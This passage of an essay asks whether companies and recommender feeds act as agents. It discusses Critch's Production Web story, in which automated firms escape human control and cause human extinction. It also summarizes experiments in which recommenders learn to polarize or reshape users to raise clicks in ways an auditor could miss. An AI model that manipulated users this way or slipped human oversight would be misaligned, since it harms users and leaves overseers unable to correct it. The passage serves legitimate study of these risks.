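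He accepts the voting paradox but denies that the group is in control, because the paradox arises only if members vote sincerely. Manager B, who opposes the launch, can claim to doubt the gain, so that a majority rejects it and the feature fails under either rule. If B and C care more about getting the company to accept their views of the gain and the harm than about the launch itself, they have reason to vote for the launch when the rule is to vote on it directly, and the feature goes live under either rule. The outcome therefore depends on what the managers care about. B's false vote also leaves the company with an official view that the gain isn't real, although two of the three managers believe it is. An observer who treated the company as a rational agent would have trouble explaining that view.

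Moen assumes that voters know how the others will vote, which is a lot to assume in a company running hundreds of experiments. No one can vote tactically in an A/B test, either. But people choose which features to test and which metrics count. Moen (2023) points out in *Groups as fictional agents* that whoever controls the agenda can effectively determine the outcome. An automatic launch rule gives much of that control to the people who wrote it. Moen regards group agency as a useful fiction. His principle of parsimony is that we should ascribe no more of a mind to a system than we need to explain what it does.

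Individualists also have a practical worry that talk of systems lets executives escape blame. Particular managers, after all, chose YouTube's viewing target. Moen (2024), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, concludes that members are responsible for their group's behaviour because they control how it forms its attitudes. Hindriks (2009) argued that the voting paradoxes don't prove otherwise, since one can still ask which members assessed the reasons badly. If the feature does serious harm, A and C both misjudged it, and C would presumably share the blame despite opposing the launch.

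List doesn't want to excuse executives either. He holds people responsible for a company's actions if they knowingly carried them out, authorized them or designed the organization that produced them. But he claims that these individual shares of responsibility may add up to less than the total. The individualists' worry seems more serious for the view that the agent is a social machine, because that view makes viewers part of the agent that caused the harm.

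### Companies as slow AI

If companies are agents that people have built, they are artificial agents of a sort. List describes them as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. Two science-fiction writers had made a similar comparison in December 2017. Charlie Stross, speaking at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called corporations old, slow AIs that use human beings as their working parts. Ted Chiang, in an essay for BuzzFeed News, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang suspected that the story appealed to technologists because their own companies pursued growth in much the same way. He wrote that the machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and question its goal. The people in a company have that ability, but the market seldom rewards them for using it.

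Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligent AI, objected to such comparisons in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the website Arbital. He granted that companies far outperform individuals at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner. But he argued that a company the size of Microsoft that took up Go in 2010 would probably have played little better than its best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move. Companies also make mistakes that outsiders can see coming. Yudkowsky contrasted them with an AI that was better than people at every kind of thinking and whose strategies they couldn't foresee.

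This is a good reply to the argument that people will manage with superintelligence because they have learned to live with corporations. It doesn't count against the narrower claim that a company can pursue a goal long after the harm has become obvious, which takes no superhuman ability. Tobacco companies did it for decades without machine learning. Companies are also getting faster, at least in departments that automate their experiments, as YouTube has.

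### Who answers for the harm

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the harm. List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. He expects AI to produce more of them, because an autonomous system might injure someone even if everyone who designs, owns or operates it takes proper care.

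A gap in responsibility doesn't prove that another agent is responsible. List points out that a hurricane can do enormous damage for which people bear little responsibility, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. To be fit for blame, an agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and act on that judgment. It must also have the relevant information and control over what it chooses. A model that only predicts clicks doesn't meet these conditions, but List argues that some companies do, because they have ethics committees and compliance departments and can answer criticism with reasons.

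List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to function as a moral agent or someone has accepted liability for what it does. Nobody should be able to avoid responsibility by saying "the algorithm did it". He is mainly concerned with medicine, finance and warfare, and would let society decide what else is high-stakes. If feeds counted, the liability condition would be the realistic one, and the platform would be the obvious party to accept liability.

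*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, argues that the conditions are too demanding. Requiring moral AI could keep an excellent diagnostic system from patients, even though regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if necessary. Transferring liability would make someone fully answerable for harm that, by hypothesis, nobody was fully responsible for. The comment favors no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without blaming anyone.

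The objection about fairness is strongest for a product that keeps learning after its maker has sold it and lost contact with it. A company keeps control of its feed. It chooses the metric, retrains the model and can withdraw it, so holding the company responsible for the results seems much less unfair. Insurance might compensate viewers, but it would give managers little reason to choose a better metric.

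### When AI systems join the staff

Whether a company can properly be blamed may depend on who does its work. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that a company can understand moral matters because its human members can. Many philosophers doubt that present AI systems understand them any better than a dog that dirties the carpet. On Storrs-Fox's account, a mixed group is culpable for a particular action only if people played an appropriate part in bringing it about, so having some human members isn't enough.

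Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group of their own that could be blamed. For example, a company's left-handed employees have no collective goals, because only the company as a whole coordinates them. If AI systems took over all the right-handed employees' jobs, the left-handed ones still wouldn't become a group agent.

YouTube's outer loop probably satisfies Storrs-Fox's condition now, since people set the metrics and review the results. But with a hundred experiments a week, review could become a formality. The company would then be less culpable for its launches because it had automated more of them, which creates an alarming incentive to automate. List's account partly addresses this problem, because whoever designed the organization that way would be responsible for the design. Storrs-Fox wants regulators and corporate leaders to make sure that people occupy the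 right positions, and suggests that, as far as possible, AI agents should act only as members of mixed groups.

Philosophers disagree about how new this problem is. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI's responsibility gap reduces to older problems about collective agency and "many hands", where many people each contribute a little to a harm. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) objected to modelling AI's responsibility on a company's, partly because a company is made up of human agents. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) gives their objection some support. It argues that teams of AI agents divide work and follow routines as organizations do, but that their behaviour rests on protocols, memory and validation, without human motivation, trust or moral agency. It therefore advises companies to connect such teams to people who remain accountable, instead of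 copying a familiar organization chart.

Besides automation, which threatens a company's grasp of moral questions, competition threatens its control over what it does. List thinks a company has control if it could have taken a safer course, as when its board considers one and rejects it. A platform's managers could reply that they had no real safer option, because viewers and advertisers would have left for a rival that kept maximizing watch time. If that is true, replacing the managers, or even the company, might change very little.

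## The view that there is a robust process but no agent

Suppose a platform launches a calmer feed, loses viewers to a rival and brings back the old one. If the same thing would have happened with other managers, at another company and against another rival, it's hard to say who the agent is, even though an outsider might think a stubborn one runs the feed. Sceptics conclude that the loop can work without an agent.

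In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch called such processes "robust agent-agnostic processes", meaning processes that tend to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps.

### A walk to a restaurant

Critch's simplest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and different people may be in front at different times. Talking the whole group out of going is sometimes easier than talking one person out of it. Critch suspects that some dangers from AI are similar. Fixing or shutting down a single system or company might not stop a harmful process, and might be harder than changing the conditions under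 which all of them operate.

An invented example shows how this could work for feeds. Ten video platforms each have 100 million hours of viewing a day. One of them drops autoplay and loses 10 million hours, of which 8 million go to the other nine. Total viewing falls by only 2 million hours, or 0.2%, even though no rival responded. If all ten drop autoplay, viewers who miss it can't switch to a platform that still has it, and total viewing could fall by as much as 100 million hours, or 10%. Ten times as many platforms acting together can therefore have up to fifty times the effect. A platform that acts alone also loses viewing time to its rivals, which gives its managers a good reason not to try.

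The restaurant example makes the idea look easier than it is, because everyone in the group wants to eat there and would probably go even without the others. It is harder to see how a group could keep heading for a place that none of its members wants to reach.

### The Production Web

Critch describes such a case in a story about the future, which he tells several times with the steps rearranged. Competing companies sell software that advises managers and soon replaces them. Companies that keep their human managers fall behind. The mostly automated ones trade with each other, at first in materials, property, construction and utilities, and eventually form a network, which Critch calls the Production Web, that can run without outside input. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Goods are so cheap and plentiful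 that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In a third, banks automate themselves rather than lose the business to digital currencies, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries either do the same or fall behind. In Critch's fast version, automated organizations that trade in a new currency begin covering the planet with factories in about a year. In every version, automation increases, human control declines, and humans go extinct.

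Critch wrote all the versions, so their similar endings are not evidence that the world would behave this way. They do make precise the claim that the order of the steps and the identity of whoever takes them make little difference to the outcome. In a shorter story that makes the same point, two countries each threaten total retaliation if their sensors detect an attack. In one variant the retaliation is automatic, and in the other, human officers have orders to retaliate when the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both variants, because the officers do what the software would have done.

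Part of YouTube's loop already looks agent-agnostic, since its tests select for the same metrics whether people or Gemini agents design the experiments. The loop depends much more on who chooses the metrics, as the switch from views to watch time showed. The sceptics would be right about the whole loop only if something outside the company forced its managers to choose roughly the metrics they did.

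### Competition as a control loop

Critch thinks that if a process keeps going despite disturbances, it probably contains a control loop. In the Production Web, the loop is competitive pressure, which favours faster producers and eliminates slower ones, including people. Someone who has identified this pressure can predict that software will replace human workers, even without knowing whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first.

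Unlike a thermostat, competition has no fixed level to return to. It corrects companies that lag behind, but the standard they have to meet keeps rising. When one route closes, nobody has to search for another. If a government bans digital currencies, some bank will automate for its own reasons, and slower banks will lose business to it. The industry as a whole has then found another way to speed up its payments. By the amended version of Beer's maxim, speed would be one of its purposes, though Critch would rather not describe it that way.

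For readers who want to treat these processes as agents, Critch offers an informal definition. An agent is a robust agent-agnostic process running on other agents if its boundary with its environment cuts across their boundaries, and if it tends to keep functioning when somebody interferes with one of those agents. A feed might fit this definition, with a boundary that would take in a viewer's clicks and an engineer's launch decisions but leave out the rest of their lives. Part of each viewer would then be inside the boundary, which would ease a difficulty for Cristianini and colleagues, who never made clear whether viewers are inside or outside the social machine.

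However, the definition can only be used to judge whether something already known to be an agent is also a process of this kind, so it can't show whether a process is an agent. Critch thinks the framing might suggest interesting research but advises against using it to interpret the stories, because the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

Critch accepts that the stories contain agents. He thinks the stories can be explained in terms of either the agents or the process, just as chemistry and biology give different but compatible descriptions of a human body. Focusing on the agents suggests giving each of them a strong preference against harming people, while focusing on the process suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Critch wants both and admits that nobody has worked out what a tolerable level would be.

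The stories assume strict competition. In a review published with the post, an otherwise admiring reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against the changes. YouTube seems to have had some freedom from competitive pressure when it switched to watch time and let views fall, but it expected to benefit from the change, so the episode doesn't show how much it would have sacrificed for its viewers.

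### Can a goal survive if nobody holds it?

The best-known objection came from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Replying to Critch in the comments, he asked why any company would maximize production if its AI systems were aligned, meaning they did what its owners wanted. If every machine in a company aims to benefit the shareholders, he argued, someone has to explain how that aim disappears and what carries out the new one. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the problem to the board. When food and oxygen ran short, he argued, aligned machines should work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories.

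Critch answered that the companies fail to strike a bargain. At first an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to carry on without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, but the board accepts this. Each step is the best a board can do while its rivals carry on, though nobody wants the result. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't agree on a way to stop together, partly because antitrust law limits such agreements.

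This dispute rests on a disagreement about the word "aligned". Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If a system has a 99.99% chance of getting each decision right, its chance of getting a million decisions right is 0.9999^1,000,000, which is practically zero. This matters most if mistakes accumulate. If people can notice and undo them, occasional errors may be harmless. Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a textbook case of misalignment. In his view, the Production Web is dangerous only to the extent that its machines are misaligned in this ordinary sense. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had made much the same objection.

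The two also disagreed about how strong competition is. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average participant saves and reinvests 99% of its income, while one participant saves only 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the more generous participant's share would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller:

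10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The generous participant's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so it keeps about 69% of its original share. This result depends heavily on how much people need to spend. If everyone else saved nearly everything and this participant saved 25%, roughly the world's savings rate when Christiano was writing, its wealth would grow only tenfold and its share would fall to a thousandth of its original size. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and comfortable would take very little of a rich economy's income, and in that case competition alone is a weak threat. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but worried about an earlier period, when groups that care only about power might gain an advantage before anyone saw a need to regulate them.

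Critch also conceded that he should have called the outcome a bargaining failure in the stories themselves, and he was willing to call the companies misaligned. He concluded that the problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, which takes skill at both cooperation and alignment. Christiano granted that competition makes companies produce and save a great deal, and that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He also agreed that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any account of AI risk.

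Critch and Christiano didn't settle why the groups that care only about power would win. Critch suggested that the parts of rival societies that value efficiency above all might cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves do. Christiano asked for a concrete example. He pointed out that American manufacturers that gave their know-how to Chinese ones would do worse than those that sold it, so competition would select against giving it away. Critch replied that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it, but companies can make that kind of deal without sharing any values. Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point.

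Carl Shulman, a researcher who sided with Christiano, added that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down, and would have every reason to if their AI advisers honestly told them that everyone was about to die. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

The objection has less force against today's feeds. In the Production Web, it is unclear why the shareholders lose out. A feed that maximizes watch time can do what its shareholders want while harming viewers, whom the company never undertook to serve in the same way. Feeds also don't involve a goal that nobody holds, since each company wants revenue and its managers choose metrics that bring it in. Applied to feeds, Critch's idea explains why replacing one company might not help, but the companies are still agents.

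### Resistance from several directions

A system can also resist reform because its members want different things. Researchers in system dynamics, the study of how feedback and delays shape behaviour over time, call this policy resistance. John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) describes it as a system's tendency to respond to an intervention in ways that delay, dilute or defeat it. Smokers who switched to low-tar cigarettes, for example, kept up their nicotine intake by taking longer drags and smoking more cigarettes.

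Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, explained the mechanism in *Thinking in Systems* (2008). Several people or organizations try to move the same quantity towards different targets, and each pushes harder the further the quantity is from its own target. Her example was the supply of illegal drugs. Addicts want the supply high, the police want it low, and dealers want it in between, so that prices stay reasonably good. If the police seize more drugs at the border, prices rise, addicts steal more to pay for them, and smugglers invest in better boats and planes. Nobody planned this joint response, and few people like the result.

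A simple model shows why the whole system seems to resist change. Suppose a platform's target for a teenager's viewing is 120 minutes a day, the teenager's is 90, and the parents' is 30. Each pushes viewing toward their own target with one unit of force for every minute of difference. The forces cancel at 80 minutes, which is nobody's target. A public health campaign then pushes viewing down with a constant force of 60 units. If only the platform responded, the campaign would reduce viewing by 60 minutes. With all three responding, viewing falls by only 20 minutes, to 60, because the platform and the teenager push up harder and the parents push down less as viewing approaches their target.

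An observer who saw only the total might mistakenly infer that "the system" wanted 80 minutes. If the platform lowered its target to 60 minutes, viewing without the campaign would settle at 60, whereas a single agent that wanted 80 would have made up the difference. This suggests that researchers could tell policy resistance from a goal of the whole system by changing what one participant wants and seeing whether the others restore the old result.

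Policy resistance also suggests looking for a shared aim instead of pushing harder. In 1966 Romania banned most abortions to raise its birth rate. The rate roughly doubled within a year, then fell back over the following years as women turned to illegal and often deadly abortions. Meadows contrasted this with Sweden, which had worried about its birth rate in the 1930s. The Swedish government found an aim it shared with families, which was that children should be wanted and well cared for, and offered contraception as well as help for parents. A platform and its critics may find it harder to agree on an aim, because the platform earns money from the time users spend on it, which the critics want to reduce.

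### What keeps a practice going

For much of the late 1970s and 1980s, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster attacked explanations, particularly in Marxist theory, that account for a practice by pointing out who benefits from it. He demanded that anyone who explains a practice this way show the mechanism by which the benefit keeps the practice going. By this standard, the fact that platforms benefit when outraged people spend more time online is not enough to show that feeds promote outrage because it benefits platforms. The benefit may be a coincidence, or the practice and the benefit may share a cause.

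His full version sets five conditions. The practice must produce the effect, and the effect must benefit some group. The people who follow the practice must not intend the effect. The group must not recognize the effect, or at least not know that the practice causes it. The effect must sustain the practice through a causal loop that passes through the group. Very few explanations in social science meet all five. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that one can have good evidence for such an explanation before finding the mechanism, as naturalists before Darwin had good evidence that animals' features suited their ways of life. The objection is fair, but the naturalists could compare many species, and there are only a few large platforms to compare.

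A/B testing provides an unusually clear mechanism, since engineers keep a feature because it raised watch time. Usually, though, the engineers' intentions explain why the feature stays, because they wanted more watch time and knew what they were keeping. Elster's kind of explanation becomes useful when they don't know why a change works. For example, a new ranking formula might happen to favour angry posts and so raise watch time. The engineers may keep the formula without having wanted or noticed the anger. The anger then persists because it benefits the platform, through the feedback loop that the test creates.

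An A/B test detects only differences between its two groups of users, on the measures it records, while it is running. A feature that drives people away after a year can win a two-week trial. A feature that made voters less keen on regulating platforms would protect the company's business with both groups equally, so the test wouldn't detect that benefit. A/B testing can therefore explain why a feed keeps changing in ways that raise watch time, but it can't by itself explain how a platform survives an investigation or a new law. That requires some other mechanism, such as lawyers, lobbyists or rivals that the law doesn't cover.

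Competition between companies could be another mechanism. Some economists have argued that firms behave as if they maximized profit, even if no manager does the calculation, because firms that behave otherwise go bankrupt. Elster was wary of this argument, partly because markets may change before they have eliminated the less profitable firms. This selection looks especially weak among large platforms, which are few and seldom fail. A company that runs a hundred experiments a week makes about 5,000 selections a year, while the market may remove one big platform in a decade. If competition does make a company change what it does, that is mostly because its managers foresee losing viewers and act in time, and List and Pettit would expect such foresight of a group agent.

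### Drift through local incentives

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these institutions serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions could drift away from what people want, even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. This would require no deliberate or even agentic action by AI systems, because individuals and institutions could cause it by following their local incentives.

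This view allows for agents within the process. Companies that lobby against regulation and states that compete for military advantage are agents by most definitions, and they act deliberately, but none of them has to aim at the overall result. Kulveit and colleagues also expect resistance to reform, for a reason consistent with Meadows's work. Limiting AI means giving up something of value, and the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the limits. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, it gains power over them just as it stops depending on their taxes.

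In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, as he reads them, include only feedback that makes the danger worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost out because of it. He also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or stop its development, which he calls a social singularity.

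The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss forces that restrain institutions, including strikes, elections and the threat of revolt. They argue that AI will weaken these forces by replacing strikers and helping governments predict unrest. They say much less about what people will do while these forces still work, and this is Jedlička's best point. His examples are weaker than his argument. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that a long period of gradual disempowerment might come before any upheaval. He shows that more than one future is possible, but he doesn't offer a way to estimate how likely each one is.

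Kulveit doesn't seem to have replied to Jedlička, but some of his other writing is relevant to the criticism. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, he complained that critics of the theory tend to shift the burden from one system to another, for instance by trusting the state to fix the economy without explaining what will keep the state in line. The same question applies to Jedlička's protesters, who would need institutions that still respond to them. But Kulveit isn't a determinist either. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he attacked a blog post by the AI company Mechanize for denying that people have any agency over the path of technology. He granted that humanity isn't a very coordinated agent now but thought it could become a better one.

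*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of whether people could deal with such problems as they emerge. People have at least begun to do so with feeds, since a Los Angeles jury has found against YouTube, and a feed cannot prevent courts from hearing such cases. How much this opposition achieves depends partly on what adapts to it. In Critch and Kulveit's accounts of competition and drift, people and institutions do most of the adapting in response to incentives, whereas a learning algorithm that could raise its own score by changing its users might do some of it on its own.

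## The view that the learning algorithm does the steering

A feed scored by clicks can raise its score by predicting better what people will click on, or by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to want cooking or football on any evening, and the feed has room for one video. The feed will be right half the time. If the viewer comes to want football nine evenings out of ten, the feed can be right 90% of the time without a better model of the viewer.

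Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks recommenders steer their users. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee, he said theory and simulations suggest that recommenders trained to maximize engagement learn to manipulate users over a long period, which makes the users more predictable. He expected this to increase polarization, since common sense suggests that people with extreme tastes are easier to predict.

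In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts even thermostats as agents, so his bolder claim is about what recommenders learn. Polarization alone wouldn't prove that claim. Extreme videos may get more clicks straight away, in which case a feed optimized only for the next click would show them too, and any change in viewers' politics would be a side effect. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether the feed would have behaved differently if its recommendations had no effect on people's tastes.

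### Present, revealed and pursued

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm's outputs cause in its own future inputs. In a feed, the mix of users may change because bored users leave, or the same users may come to want different things. The shift can be harmless or even intended. A collision alarm that works makes drivers brake, which changes the data it receives next.

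An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve the learner's score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn to cause the shift more often than chance, and pursued if the learner actually does so. For example, a news feed scores better if hard-to-predict readers leave, so the incentive to drive them away is present. A model that trains on one click at a time gets no information about who left, so the incentive may stay hidden. A process that compares whole models after a month could reveal the incentive, although driving away the right readers might still be too hard to learn.

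The cooking and football example shows only that an incentive is present. Russell's conclusion requires recommenders to pursue it.

### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two problems simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first problem, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step, with squared error as its loss. Both numbers have a mean of zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first number is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Otherwise, it has a variance of σ².

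The intended solution is to predict zero for both numbers, which gives an average loss of σ² + 1 per step. A learner that predicts just above 0.5 for the second number raises its average loss on that number to about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but its loss on the first number is zero from the next step onwards. This trick therefore gives a lower long-run average loss when σ² exceeds 0.25. If σ² is 1, the intended solution has an average loss of 2 per step, while the trick averages about 2.25 on the first step and 1.25 on each step after that.

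Ordinary training almost never produced the trick. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error on the current step, which for the second number always means moving the prediction back towards zero. The trick reduces the error one step later, on the other number, and the training rule doesn't link that reduction to the prediction that caused it.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it ranks them by their latest score, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this loop added, learners often ended up using the trick. Noise sometimes pushes a learner's second prediction above 0.5, and with σ² at 1 that learner's average loss is 1.25, compared with 2 for the others. The outer loop therefore copies it, even though each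 copy's own training keeps pushing the second prediction back towards zero. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it one point in the next round. Always cooperating averages zero points per round, and always defecting averages minus a half, but a learner meant to maximize only its score in the current round should defect. Learners defected under ordinary training, but often cooperated under population-based training with large populations.

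Part of the explanation is that the outer loop takes more rounds into account than the learners do. But cooperation also appeared when the outer loop stepped in after every round and so couldn't take later rounds into account. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it picked up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its present score is higher, and the outer loop copies it. To check, they ran a learner with no outer loop that estimated each action's value from past rewards. It always defected unless they fixed its starting state and gave it one artificial memory, and with those changes it cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

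A model trained only for short-term results can still influence people in ways that improve long-term results, if the process that selects models favors those results. Sometimes this influence arises even when selection is also based on short-term results. An auditor who read only the model's training objective would correctly find nothing in it that rewards influencing people, but would miss the influence that training and selection produce together.

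### A simulated news feed

The same paper applies population-based training to a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, the user's interest in that topic grows. Users who like what they see come back more often, and the others gradually leave. Twenty small neural networks learned to predict which article each user would choose, and in half the runs an outer loop copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

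The outer loop made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. Krueger and colleagues built some change in users into the simulation, so only the extra change under the outer loop matters. That extra change appeared only among networks with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, the outer loop was associated with less change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The pattern also depended on user loyalty changing faster than interests, which may or may not be true of real readers.

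Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between similar environments at every step. If a learner makes its users predictable, the next learner to serve them gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the first one. In the two small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour nearly to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on how much users changed. The copies of the service had become different from one another, so behaviour that suited one didn't necessarily suit the next.

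### Engineers as an outer loop

An engineer who runs an A/B test and keeps the winner does by hand roughly what population-based training does automatically. The test lasts days or weeks, far longer than the single click the model trains on. If one version makes its users more predictable during the test, the resulting extra clicks count in its favour, even if nobody notices where they came from.

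A/B testing resembles population-based training less closely in the details. Population-based training did the most harm with large populations and frequent copying. A typical A/B test compares two versions and takes two weeks, which allows about 26 rounds a year for any one part of the product. YouTube runs about a hundred experiments a week, but they mostly change parts of a system, so they aren't a population of a hundred complete, competing systems. The outer loop in the simulations also copied the trained networks themselves, including all their learned behavior. Engineers often launch a new setting or design instead and then keep retraining the model on fresh clicks, so behavior stored only in the old weights may disappear.

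Engineers can also refuse to launch a version because they dislike how it works, which the copying rule can't do. This helps only if they notice the problem, and on a dashboard, a version that slowly narrows people's tastes looks much like one that is good at guessing them.

Random assignment incidentally provides some protection. When a company draws new groups for each experiment, users shaped by last month's version are split evenly between the groups, so they give neither new version an advantage. This works much like context swapping. Selection can then favor only influence that improves a version's results before the test ends.

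A longer test weakens the protection. Suppose a new ranking rule lowers watch time by 1% for two weeks, while viewers get used to a narrower range of videos, and raises it by 3% from then on. A company would reject the rule after a two-week test but accept it after an eight-week test, which would show an average gain of (2 × −1% + 6 × 3%)/8 = 2%. Companies have good reasons to run long tests, such as catching features that wear people out, but a long test that measures only watch time also selects for rules that slowly influence viewers.

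### Recommenders that look ahead

Some recommenders can take later clicks into account without an outer loop. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward over a series of actions, and Meta and YouTube have worked on using it for recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that such a system can increase its reward through what they call user tampering, in which it changes a person's opinions in ways that lead to more clicks later.

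They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect users' opinions in a way that raises its expected reward. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend through the same training in a world where recommendations didn't change opinions. This comparison is needed for Russell's claim because it excludes a feed that shows extreme videos only for their immediate clicks.

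Their simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each of them 30 political articles in turn. The strong left-winger started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%, an effect loosely based on research into social media. The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, which the user seldom clicked on, and in the second half recommended articles from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. It couldn't polarize the centrist, so it recommended what that user already liked.

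This could produce more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing articles would get an expected 12 clicks from the strong left-winger. If *n* right-wing articles were enough to raise the chance of a click to 75%, the expected total would be 0.1*n* + 0.75(30 − *n*), which exceeds 12 as long as *n* is 16 or less.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with whichever source had done best. It earned rewards similar to the recommender's, so the recommender gained little by tampering, yet it learned the same strategy each time they retrained it. They accept that the simulation is highly abstract and shows little about how tampering would look on a real platform. They also assumed the psychological effect that the recommender exploits. If people respond to opposing views differently, this strategy would fail, although a capable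 learner might find one that worked on them.

### Pricing the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that anyone who chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, how its users will change. Russell co-wrote it and cites it in his Senate testimony. The paper proposes that companies predict the change before launch. A model learns from past records how users' tastes respond to what they see, then simulates how the same users' tastes would change under a new recommender.

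Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining this and name two reference points they consider fairly safe: the tastes users started with, and the tastes they would have developed with a feed that picked at random. They then ask how much a user with each set of tastes would have valued the items the real user chose. They add these two values to ordinary engagement to get a combined score, which they also used as a training target. Their simulated users behaved more predictably with some tastes than with others, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward the more predictable tastes.

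| Recommender | Engagement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long-sighted | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 16.05 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by about 31% but made the combined score much worse. Judged by the tastes users had at the start, what they chose under the long-sighted recommender had no value (−0.08). The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction, though less strongly, so removing a recommender's foresight doesn't make it harmless.

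The penalty worked, which is unsurprising because the system was trained on the score used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30% compared with the long-sighted recommender and 8% compared with the short-sighted one. A company that celebrates gains of 0.06% would be very unlikely to accept either loss. They also chose a setting in which a long-sighted recommender would act on its incentive, and they caution that real recommenders may not.

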